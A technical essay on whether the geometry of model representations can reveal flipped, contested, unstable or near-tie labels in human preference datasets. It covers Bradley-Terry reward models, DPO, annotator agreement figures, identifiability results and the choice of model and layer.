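# Using representation overlap to detect inconsistent labels in human preference data

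## Preference labels, reward models and the kinds of inconsistency

Preference data are records of which of two AI-written responses to the same prompt a person chose. Developers train chat assistants on these records because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Some choices are mistakes, some reflect tastes on which sensible people differ, and some would be reversed if the same person saw the same pair a week later.

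Models that learn from human preference data turn each response into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before they score it. Researchers have tried to find annotators' suspect choices by looking at where responses fall in the space of representations, which would be far cheaper than paying people to relabel everything. Judging whether this can work requires knowing how a choice becomes a score and what can be wrong with a choice.

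### From one choice to a score

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and working in dish soap. Response B advises a hot wash and a tumble dryer, which would set the stain. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

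The best-known public collection of such pairs is Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("HH" for helpful and harmless). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic built it. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and saw two possible responses at each turn. In about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the response labelled "chosen" for training is the one they did not pick. Roughly twenty prolific workers supplied about 80 percent of the data. Anthropic vetted them mainly on the quality of their dialogues. It did not screen them for agreement with anyone else's choices, which it measured only afterwards.

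"Chosen" means only that the crowdworker preferred a response to the alternative. Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations in the harmlessness part and judged 43.7 percent of them harmful. In these cases the crowdworker had picked the less bad of two bad responses. Such a label can be correct as a comparison and still look like an error to someone who reads only the chosen response.

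A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score that predicts human preference. It usually starts life as an ordinary language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token at each of its layers. Its last step, the unembedding layer, converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes removing that last step and training the model to output a single number instead. In the standard design, as laid out by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model reads the prompt and the response together, and a small linear layer takes the final hidden state at the last real token and turns it into the score:

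r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a GPT-2 model for this purpose. The representation h in that model has 1,280 entries, and the score is a weighted sum of them plus b.

For a pair, the constant cancels, and the difference in scores depends only on the difference between the two hidden states:

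r_A − r_B = w · (h_A − h_B)

The pair-difference vector, h_A − h_B, represents a preference pair as a single point in representation space. Most methods for finding bad labels use either this vector or the two hidden states separately.

### What a flipped label does to training

The score needs a link to the human choice, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

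P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

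and the quantity inside the brackets is the reward gap: the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Say the model currently scores the cold-water answer at 1.8 and the tumble-dryer answer at 0.8. With A recorded as chosen, the gap is 1, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Now suppose the annotator's finger slipped and the file lists B as chosen. The scores are the same, but the gap is −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

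The gradient tells a similar story. Its size with respect to the gap is σ(−gap), which is the probability the model gives to the choice *not* recorded. A correct label on this pair pulls with strength 0.27 and a flipped one with strength 0.73, in the opposite direction along the same pair-difference vector. The imbalance grows with the model's confidence:

| r_A − r_B | Loss if A is recorded | Loss if B is recorded | Pull towards A if A is recorded | Pull towards B if B is recorded |
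|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a score difference of 3, one flipped label produces a gradient about as large as that of twenty correct labels combined. At a difference of 0, flipping the label doesn't change the loss. Searching for high loss will therefore find flips on easy pairs but miss them on close ones.

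Suppose many pairs are so alike that the model has to give them all the same gap, and 73 percent of the labels favour A-type responses while 27 percent favour B-type ones. Under the same formula, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability matches those proportions, at a gap of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap is the same whether the 27 percent are misclicks or labels from people who prefer the other response. This is because Bradley-Terry treats every choice as a noisy reading of one underlying strength per response, so it cannot represent a second opinion separately from noise.

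In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and trains the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. Each response's score is how much more probable the model makes it than a frozen reference copy does. DPO's gradient has the same weighting as the reward-model gradient above, so flipped labels on easy pairs also contribute disproportionately large gradients in DPO.

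### Four ways a label can be unreliable

People in the field often call all of this "noise". The word covers at least four situations that call for different remedies.

A *wrong label* is one that the annotator would withdraw on careful rereading, or that nearly all careful judges reject. An example is the red-wine pair with the tumble-dryer response recorded as chosen. The annotator may have misclicked, skimmed, or not known that heat sets stains.

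A *contested pair* is one on which careful annotators stably prefer different responses. Suppose someone asks what to do after their sister left them off her wedding guest list. One response sympathises at length and asks how they are feeling, and the other gives three short practical suggestions. Half the annotators pick the first and half the second, and each would make the same choice again next month. Both groups have reasons for their choice, and neither has made a mistake.

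An *unstable label* is one that the same annotator would not reliably give again. Suppose an annotator compares two summaries of a rental contract, one complete but with the deposit slightly wrong, the other accurate but missing the clause on pets. These differences matter, but the annotator has no settled view on how to weigh a small error against an omission, and so may prefer one summary in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

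A *near-tie* is a pair whose two responses are about equally good, so the forced choice between them carries little information. For example, a user asks for a name for a grey cat, and one response suggests "Ash" while the other suggests "Smoky". Real datasets contain many near-ties. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes one from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

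The four kinds can occur together or separately. A near-tie will often get an unstable label because little favours either side. But the rental summaries are far from interchangeable, and each annotator's label for the wedding pair would be perfectly stable.

A dataset with one label per pair records all four identically. Each becomes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and nothing distinguishes a misclick from an honest difference of taste. Collecting a single label is common because a fixed budget then covers more pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that they usually did this to get as many labelled comparisons as they could. When annotators do provide extra detail, developers tend to discard it before training. Rating scales commonly run from "A much better" to "B much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle,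 but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons at the weakest preference strength, which should have removed some near-ties, and gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

### How often annotators agree

Papers on reward models often put agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) gives this range and cites three earlier works for it, but those works measured different things.

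The figure of about 60 percent comes from a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, in which people chose the best of four texts. Two of the paper's authors made the same choice 61 or 62 percent of the time, depending on the task. The paid labelers agreed with each other 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on the other. Random choices among four texts would agree 25 percent of the time, so these rates can't be compared directly with agreement on a choice between two, where random choices would agree 50 percent of the time.

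In their 2020 summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues used pairwise comparisons and found that labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80 percent on the easiest, and about 95 percent on those they had discussed. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that a good share of the disagreement in this task came from people overlooking things or weighing them hastily, though it may also reflect colleagues giving way to each other.

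The third source, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), reports that a held-out annotator agreed with the majority vote of three others 66 percent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports agreement among InstructGPT's labelers of 72.6 percent for those who produced the training data and 77.3 percent for a separate group who did not. These figures are at the upper end of the range, though Quan does not cite this paper for it.

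In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 examples, and this is the figure usually quoted for HH-RLHF. They suspected that the sample was a poor one, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Later papers sometimes quote the figure as agreement among annotators, but it doesn't measure how often two HH-RLHF crowdworkers would agree with each other.

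It is tempting to read these rates as error rates. Quan does so, inferring at least 25 percent noise from agreement of at most 75 percent. That is too quick even if every pair has a right answer. When two people disagree about such a pair, only one of them is wrong. If annotators erred independently, 75 percent agreement would put each one's error rate near 15 percent, and 63 percent agreement would put it near 25. And if some pairs are contested, part of the disagreement isn't error at all. (Errors that both annotators share push the other way, since they count as agreement.)

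Newer agreement figures are similar. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that two annotators pick the same response in 72.1 percent of cases, and *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80 percent agreement on 300 sampled pairs. Filtering explains much of why some datasets look far more reliable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from NVIDIA, measures agreement with a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.843 after the team kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair and discarded pairs where those annotations still differed widely. It rose to 0.878 when the team also removed ties. The dataset's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports 0.890 over 40,476 pairs. By contrast, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations on each of about 10,000 pairs. It reports a kappa of 0.268 and diverging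 preferences in about 39 percent of the pairs.

These figures all measure agreement between different people, and far fewer studies ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and favoured the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 58.6 percent where they had first called one response slightly better and 73.9 percent where they had called it much better. The sample is tiny and the task unusual (the responses drew on participants' personal details), so I wouldn't rely on the exact values. Still, the participants failed to repeat their own choices about as often as annotators in other studies fail to match each other's, and a single label per pair would not reveal this inconsistency.

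### The question for representations

Relabelling can separate the four kinds of inconsistency, given enough people and enough repeats, but it is expensive. The geometry of a model's representations might replace some of that relabelling. Overlap here means a region of representation space where examples with opposite preference labels lie close together. We need to find out whether unreliable labels sit in such regions. Near-ties plausibly do, but the flipped red-wine label might lie far from any overlap, among hundreds of similar pairs that annotators labelled correctly. We also need to find out whether a misclick can be distinguished from an honest difference of taste when both fall in the same region. If a method can find unreliable labels but can't make that distinction, a developer who deletes every pair it flags will discard minority preferences along with the mistakes.

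## What overlap can and cannot reveal about a label

A pair's position in representation space is evidence about its label, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence can be. Pick one direction in the space and let z be the pair's position along it. The difference in reward scores, r_A − r_B, is one such position. Let p(z) be the chance that the annotator truly prefers response A at that position, and let e be the flip rate, the chance that the file records the opposite of the true preference. The file can list A as chosen for two reasons: the annotator preferred A and nothing went wrong, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives

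P(A recorded at z) = (1 − e) · p(z) + e · (1 − p(z))

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build their method for noisy preference pairs on this formula. Its second term counts the flips, so the chance that a recorded A is a flip is that term's share of the total:

P(flip, given A recorded at z) = e(1 − p(z)) / [(1 − e)p(z) + e(1 − p(z))]

### Where a flip stands out

Suppose the pairs form two equally large bell-shaped clusters along z, each with variance 1. Pairs where annotators truly prefer A centre on +1, and pairs where they truly prefer B centre on −1. Dividing the bell curve for A by the sum of the two curves gives the probability that annotators truly prefer A at z, p(z) = σ(2z), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference of 2z. Suppose also that one label in ten flips, regardless of where the pair lies along z.

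| Position z | True chance of preferring A | Share of labels recorded as A | Chance that a recorded A is a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

At z = −2, well inside the region where B is better, a label for A is a flip with probability 0.86. At z = 0, in the middle of the overlap, the probability is 0.10 for either label. This is the base rate, so the representations add no information about whether a label there is flipped.

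A label recorded as A is more likely than not to be a flip only where p(z) is less than e, which here means z below about −1.1. Suppose a detector is given the exact values of p and e and flags every label that is more likely than not to be a flip. It would find 46 percent of the flips, and 74 percent of its flags would be correct. No detector that uses only z can do better at that threshold. This detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, is 0.92, even though it misses more than half the flips and about a quarter of its flags are wrong.

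Moving the clusters changes the picture a great deal:

| Distance between cluster centres | AUROC | Flips found | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 4% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 46% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 93% | 95% |

Flipped labels are therefore hard to detect where representations overlap. A method that flags pairs because they lie in the overlap will collect near-ties and contested pairs, with flips no more common than in the rest of the data. The detectors described later, which compare a label with its neighbours, find flips mainly in regions where the neighbours agree.

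The calculation also depends heavily on the flip rate e, which we can't determine from the positions of the points. If only one label in a hundred flips, the same surprising A at z = −2 has a 0.36 probability of being a flip, so it is more likely an honest but unusual preference.

### Flips that depend on the pair

A constant flip rate is a simplifying assumption. It fits misclicks and corrupted files, but an annotator skimming two long answers will surely make more mistakes than one comparing two short ones. Researchers call the errors random noise when the rate is constant and instance-dependent noise when it varies with the example.

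The main instance-dependent pattern to worry about is noise that peaks in the overlap. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) define "boundary-consistent" noise as flips that become more frequent as p gets closer to one half. They consider it reasonable for human annotation, since harder items should attract more errors. If the flip rate in the example is 0.3 at z = 0 and 0.02 at z = −2, a recorded A at z = −2 is a flip with probability 0.53 instead of 0.86, so even the detector's best case is close to a coin toss. At z = 0, the probability rises to 0.30, but it is the same for both labels. That rate also can't be read off the data, because when p is one half, the recorded labels split evenly whether none of them or 40 percent of them are flipped.

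The damage done in training may not show which kind of noise is present. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, corrupted the resulting labels in three ways, and trained a smaller language model on each version with DPO. The first method flipped labels at random. The second picked the winner using a sigmoid of the score difference, and the third added Gaussian error to each score before comparing them, so both flipped close pairs most often. At the same overall noise rate, all three did about the same harm on summarization and dialogue. Raising the noise rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30 percent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. The kind of noise still matters a great deal for finding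 the flips, because only random flipping leaves many of them deep inside the opposite cluster.

Learning the right preference is easier than finding the wrong labels. Rearranging the formula gives

2 · P(A recorded) − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)

As long as e stays below one half, the two sides have the same sign, so the response that most people prefer also wins most of the recorded labels. Menon and colleagues prove that an algorithm that converges on the best classifier for the noisy data also converges on the best one for clean data, even if the flip rate varies between examples. A reward model can therefore learn which response usually wins from a dataset in which nobody could identify the flipped labels.

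That guarantee requires the flip rate at each position to be the same in both directions, which may well not hold for preference data. Suppose 70 percent of annotators would prefer a short accurate answer to a long padded one if they read both carefully, but 40 percent of that group are swayed by length and choose the long one, while nobody errs the other way. The short answer then gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the labels, and the majority is reversed. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies noise of this general kind and concludes that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the distribution.

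Xu and colleagues make strong assumptions. They argue that a fixed flip rate is implausible because annotation errors depend on what the annotator is reading, and they model each pair's flip probability as a logistic function of response length, perplexity (how improbable the text is to the model) and the gap between the model's own implicit rewards. In one test they flipped 40 percent of the training labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from AI ratings. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model then ranked 51.9 percent of clean test pairs correctly when trained with ordinary DPO, and 70.8 percent when trained with their method. But they generated the flips with a logistic model that used the same family of features, though they gave their method only the length features. The result shows that flips can be recovered when they follow a simple rule in observable features. Their proof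 that the estimated flip rates converge also relies on a doubtful assumption, that the model already has the true preferences right.

### Two explanations, one dataset

So far p has stood for the true preference, but the labels alone don't determine p, because misclicks and a real minority can produce the same labels. The 73/27 example under Bradley-Terry showed this, and the flip formula has the same weakness. If 70 percent of the labels at some position favour A, the formula fits p = 1 with e = 0.3 (all flips), p = 0.7 with e = 0 (all real disagreement), and mixtures such as p = 0.75 with e = 0.1. A million more labels would fix the 0.70 to three decimal places but would not rule out any of these explanations.

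Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how far the ambiguity extends. They suppose that each annotator has some stable disposition towards a pair, and code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. Three quantities then describe the pair:

- μ, the average answer over everyone;
- τ, the variance between annotators' own average answers, which measures persistent disagreement;
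- α, the share of answers that are really "no preference", which a forced choice turns into a coin toss.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. Every combination of α and τ with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fits the data equally well. For a 70/30 split, μ = 0.4, so τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 and α from 0 to 0.6. If two such explanations call for different actions, any test based on these labels alone has an error rate of at least one half under one of them. Better representations can't help, because the theorem holds even with unlimited labels on the same pair.

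Three populations illustrate the theorem. In each, 70 percent of the labels favor A. In the first, everyone prefers A, but each label has an independent 30 percent chance of being flipped. In the second, 70 percent of annotators always choose A and 30 percent always choose B. In the third, each annotator prefers A on 40 percent of occasions and has no preference on the rest, when they choose at random.

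| What an analyst could measure | Everyone prefers A, 30% flips | Stable 70/30 split | Mostly no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two different annotators disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| The same annotator disagrees with their earlier label | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Annotators decline to choose, if allowed | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The first two rows are what ordinary preference datasets provide at best, and they are identical across the three columns.

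### What breaks the tie

Asking the same annotators again distinguishes the stable split from the other two populations. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves, equals exactly τ/2. In the table, the stable split gives 0.42 − 0 = 0.42, half its τ of 0.84, and the other two populations give zero. Letting annotators abstain or declare a tie reveals α directly, which identifies the third population.

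Real people seem to show a gap of this kind. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some of the same ambiguous images again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.788, while different annotators' ratings across the dataset correlated at 0.673, so only part of the disagreement was persistent. Judging images is, however, a different task from choosing between chatbot answers.

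Repeating a question doesn't reveal errors that an annotator makes consistently. The identity assumes that the two answers are independent once the annotator's disposition is fixed, so an error counts as noise only if it varies between repeats. An annotator who doesn't know that heat sets a wine stain will choose the tumble dryer both times, and the wrong label will count as persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that stable variation may reflect different values or merely different readings of the task.

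More votes from different people help only under an extra assumption. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) show that one noisy label per item can't determine the clean label, but that with two classes, three or more labels per item are enough. They assume that each item has one hidden true class, shared by everyone who labels it, so votes on the same item are right or wrong relative to a common answer. The theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, in which no number of anonymous votes is enough, doesn't make this assumption, so the two results are compatible. The assumption is reasonable for the wine stain, but a contested pair has no common answer to recover, and the method would count the smaller camp's votes as mistakes.

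Nguyen and colleagues also avoid paying for extra labels by using those of an item's nearest neighbours in feature space, hypothesizing that similar items receive similar labels. Most representation-based detectors make the same trade-off, which also requires assuming that each item has a single true class.

If the dataset kept annotator identities, using them is cheaper than collecting repeat labels. Under a stable split, annotators who choose B on one pair should tend to choose the B-type response on similar pairs, whereas under random flips the B labels should be scattered across all annotators. Representations can be used to identify which pairs are similar. This evidence is weaker than a true repeat, because two pairs that a model represents similarly may still differ in a way that matters to the annotator.

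Expert anchors are pairs whose right answer is beyond dispute, either because they are trivially easy or because experts have checked them. Where p = 1, the share of labels against the right answer is e. If noise peaks near the boundary, as Menon and colleagues think plausible, the error rate on easy anchors will be too low for hard pairs, and an analyst who applies it to them will mistake some errors for real disagreement. Anchors therefore need to include hard pairs as well as easy ones, but experts are least likely to agree on the hard pairs.

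Without repeated comparisons from each user, vote counts can also misrepresent the average preference. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer A with a reward gap of 1, while 30 percent prefer B with a gap of 4. Under Bradley-Terry, A wins 52 percent of single votes, yet the average gap favours B by 0.5. The sigmoid flattens large gaps, so vote counts understate strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues had shown that with one comparison per user, no number of users is enough to recover average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that must be detected. A naive method needs on the order of 1/Δ². Platforms rarely have these repeats. A January 2024 release of Arena, the site where users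 vote between chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all prompts.

Saravanan and colleagues give label counts that guarantee the right decision between denoising a pair, keeping its disagreement and asking for more information. For a single pair whose τ and α lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds, at 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 61,000 anonymous labels, 15,000 repeats and 1,000 answers with abstention allowed. These are worst-case figures. In their simulations, which had larger margins, 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough. But no developer would buy even 512 labels for one pair, so in practice the analyst has to pool evidence across pairs that a model represents as similar. The conclusion then depends on how accurately the model's representations capture similarity between pairs.

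### Im and Li's theory of separated clusters

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses the geometry of embeddings (another word for representations) to develop a theory of how well separated the clusters must be for noise not to matter. Each statement in the data has the same two possible short answers, one preferred for positive statements and the other for negative statements. Im and Li represent each statement by the language model's final hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B these vectors have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation under 1 percent of the mean, so Im and Li treat them as points on a sphere.

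The theory models the positive and negative statements as two von Mises-Fisher distributions, the equivalent of bell-shaped clusters for points on a sphere. The density at a point x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is the cluster's mean direction and κ sets how tightly the points gather around it. The rescaled concentration is γ = 2κ/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the angle between the two mean directions is 2φ. The chance that a point belongs to the positive cluster is σ(κ(μ₊ − μ₋) · x), which has the same form as σ(2z) in the example above.

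The labels contain two kinds of noise, which match two of the three corruptions that Gao and colleagues used. In "mislabeled" data, each label is flipped with a fixed probability ε. In "uncertain" data, each label is drawn from the sigmoid of the true reward difference divided by a constant ω, so flips are most likely when the two responses have similar true rewards, and they become more common as ω grows.

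The argument runs through the first steps of training. At the start, the model's weights move along the difference between the average embedding of statements labelled positive and the average of those labelled negative. Random flips mix the two groups, which shrinks this difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε but, on average, doesn't turn it. At 30 percent noise, 40 percent of its length remains and it still points the right way. What noise does is make the direction harder to estimate: with the signal at 40 percent, sampling error matters more, and a developer needs about six times as many examples for the same accuracy. For N examples, the theorem bounds the model's error rate on new data, with high probability, by

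risk ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, provided that

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

The noise rate doesn't appear in the first line. In the second line, the same small bound holds for every noise rate below the threshold, which rises towards one half as the clusters tighten or the dataset grows. The proof also requires the angle φ to be large enough.

No real dataset comes close to meeting the formal conditions. The full theorem requires cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 0.2, so the cluster means must be at least 157 degrees apart. It also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N), which at such an angle requires more than 26 billion examples. The theorem is better read as an account of which quantities matter than as a guarantee developers could rely on.

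The simulations are more useful for that reason. Im and Li sampled points in 512 dimensions, varying γ from 1/8 to 2 and the number of examples from 200 to 2,000. They then trained a linear model with three preference losses, including DPO's. With tight clusters, test accuracy barely changed under moderate noise and dropped steeply only as the flip rate neared one half. With loose clusters or few examples, accuracy fell at lower flip rates. Uncertain labels gave similar curves.

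They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of persona statements from Anthropic, which test whether a model endorses a given attitude, and added the noise themselves. They avoided HH-RLHF because they regarded it as already 25 to 30 percent noisy. Statements about a "willingness to make acausal trades" were well separated, and those about a "desire to remove safety precautions" much less so. Accuracy on the well-separated behaviour held up to a higher noise rate. Repeating the mislabelling test with two other models gave the same ordering, with the instruction-tuned model the most robust on both behaviours and the 3B model the least. Im and Li measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of positive and negative statements:

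| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Two behaviours and three models are weak evidence for a general law, since they differ in more than separation. The measure is also a raw distance, not adjusted for the spread of each cluster, and the worked example shows that detection depends on distance relative to spread.

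The larger gap in applying these results to preference data is that the clusters contain statements, not preference pairs. The chosen and rejected responses in a pair answer the same prompt and share most of their content, so the chosen and rejected clusters may overlap almost completely even when every label is right. The experiments don't test whether pair-difference vectors form two clean clusters, or whether human errors fall where the simulated ones did.

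Im and Li suggest that practitioners check the separation of their data before training and switch to a noise-robust loss if it is poor. But poor separation is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks the measured distance by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so 25 percent noise halves it even though the representations stay the same. Near-ties and contested pairs shrink it as well. Im and Li also warn that a dataset with well-defined preferences can look poorly separated in a given model's representations. In their table, for example, the separation for the safety-precautions statements more than doubles, from 3.3 to 7.2, between models given the same statements and labels.

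## Choosing the model, the layer and the measure of overlap

Im and Li found that separation varies between models, so measured overlap describes a dataset only as one model represents it. The measurement also depends on the layer and tokens used, whether each point represents a response or a pair, and which statistic summarizes the overlap. Poor choices can hide flipped labels or produce overlap that a better representation would remove.

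### A model that hasn't trained on the suspect labels

The most convenient model is the reward model that the developer has already trained on the data. Its representations are trained to predict preference, but they may also have been fitted to the labelling mistakes. Suppose the red-wine pair is mislabelled, with the tumble-dryer answer as the chosen one. At first its reward gap is negative, and it lies among correctly labelled pairs that contradict its label. Further training can shift the two hidden states until the gap turns positive and the pair lies among pairs that agree with its label. The representations then no longer reveal the mistake. Across a whole dataset, the same process separates the two classes, so overlap measured on training data is too low.

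Reward models easily memorise their training data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes "high memorisation" in reward models, whose performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. Cohere instead trained in two stages and kept about 350,000 high-quality samples for the second stage. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley-Terry reward model retrained on randomly flipped labels fits the noisy data while its best performance steadily declines.

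Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, trace memorisation to the training objective. If a label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ) · (loss on the true label) + ρ · (loss on the wrong label)

so training always rewards some fit to the errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because when ρ is below one half the best prediction still favours the true label. What matters as well is that the file holds one fixed label per pair, and a large network can fit those labels one by one.

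Cross-fitting is the usual way to avoid this problem. The developer splits the data into, for example, five folds, trains five reward models on four folds each, and uses each model to represent only the fold it wasn't trained on. Each conversation should stay within one fold, since HH-RLHF contains comparisons from successive turns of the same conversation. The five models produce different representation spaces, so distances between vectors from different models are not meaningful. Cross-fitting also doesn't protect against errors that occur throughout the dataset. If annotators consistently and wrongly prefer padded answers, all five models will learn that preference.

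*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a stricter method. The curators trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs, then kept an unverified pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either AI judges or their best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed. The gold model can't have memorised the labels it checks, but it will miss any kinds of error that the human verifiers consistently missed.

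A frozen pretrained model needs no verified set and places the whole dataset in one space. Pan and colleagues freeze their encoder so that distances reflect the similarity of the texts and don't change during training. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also takes distances from a language model's embeddings, and uses a few clean labels to estimate how noisy each of the other labels is. A frozen model can still depend on the labels being audited. The main encoder in the optimal-transport experiments is a reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data. Anyone who borrows such a model should check whether that data included the pairs under audit.

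A model with less preference training may perform only modestly worse. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze a range of models and trained small classifiers to predict six properties of a response, such as harmlessness and correctness, from the models' representations. On the easier version of the test, a baseline built on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2 percent, and a reward model trained from the same LLaMA model on large-scale preference data averaged 79.6 percent. These are ratings of single responses, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how well either model would represent pairs.

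### Layers and tokens

In a reward model, the natural vector to use is the top-layer hidden state, because the score is computed from it. A pretrained model's top layer is used to predict the next token, so information about preference may be easier to extract from a lower layer.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared layers using linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on frozen activations. Their data came from Nectar, a collection of responses ranked by GPT-4. In the 28-layer model Qwen 3 0.6B, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early layers, peaked around layer 15, and then levelled off or fell slightly. They recommend layers between one half and two thirds of the way through the model when there is no validation set. When there is one, the analyst should use it to pick the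 layer and then measure overlap on different pairs, because the best of 28 layers will score well partly by chance.

The choice of tokens mattered less. The last token, the token with the largest activations and the average over the response worked equally well for clustering and probe accuracy, but averaging over the prompt as well made the clusters indistinguishable.

Averaging over the prompt and response together, which gives the full average, shrinks the difference between two responses to the same prompt. These language models process text from left to right, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever response follows. Suppose a prompt of 300 tokens has average activation p, and two responses of 100 tokens each have averages a and b. The full averages are 0.75p + 0.25a and 0.75p + 0.25b. The difference between the responses is now a quarter of its original size, and differences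 between prompts dominate the plot. If the second response is 200 tokens long instead, its full average is 0.6p + 0.4b. Subtracting this from the first full average leaves a prompt term of 0.15p, which appears only because the responses differ in length.

### Single responses or pairs

A preference label compares two responses, and the reward gap depends only on their pair-difference vector. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) similarly treats reward modelling as binary classification, where the input is an ordered pair of responses and swapping them flips the label. Overlap between pair-difference vectors with opposite labels therefore directly shows conflicting choices.

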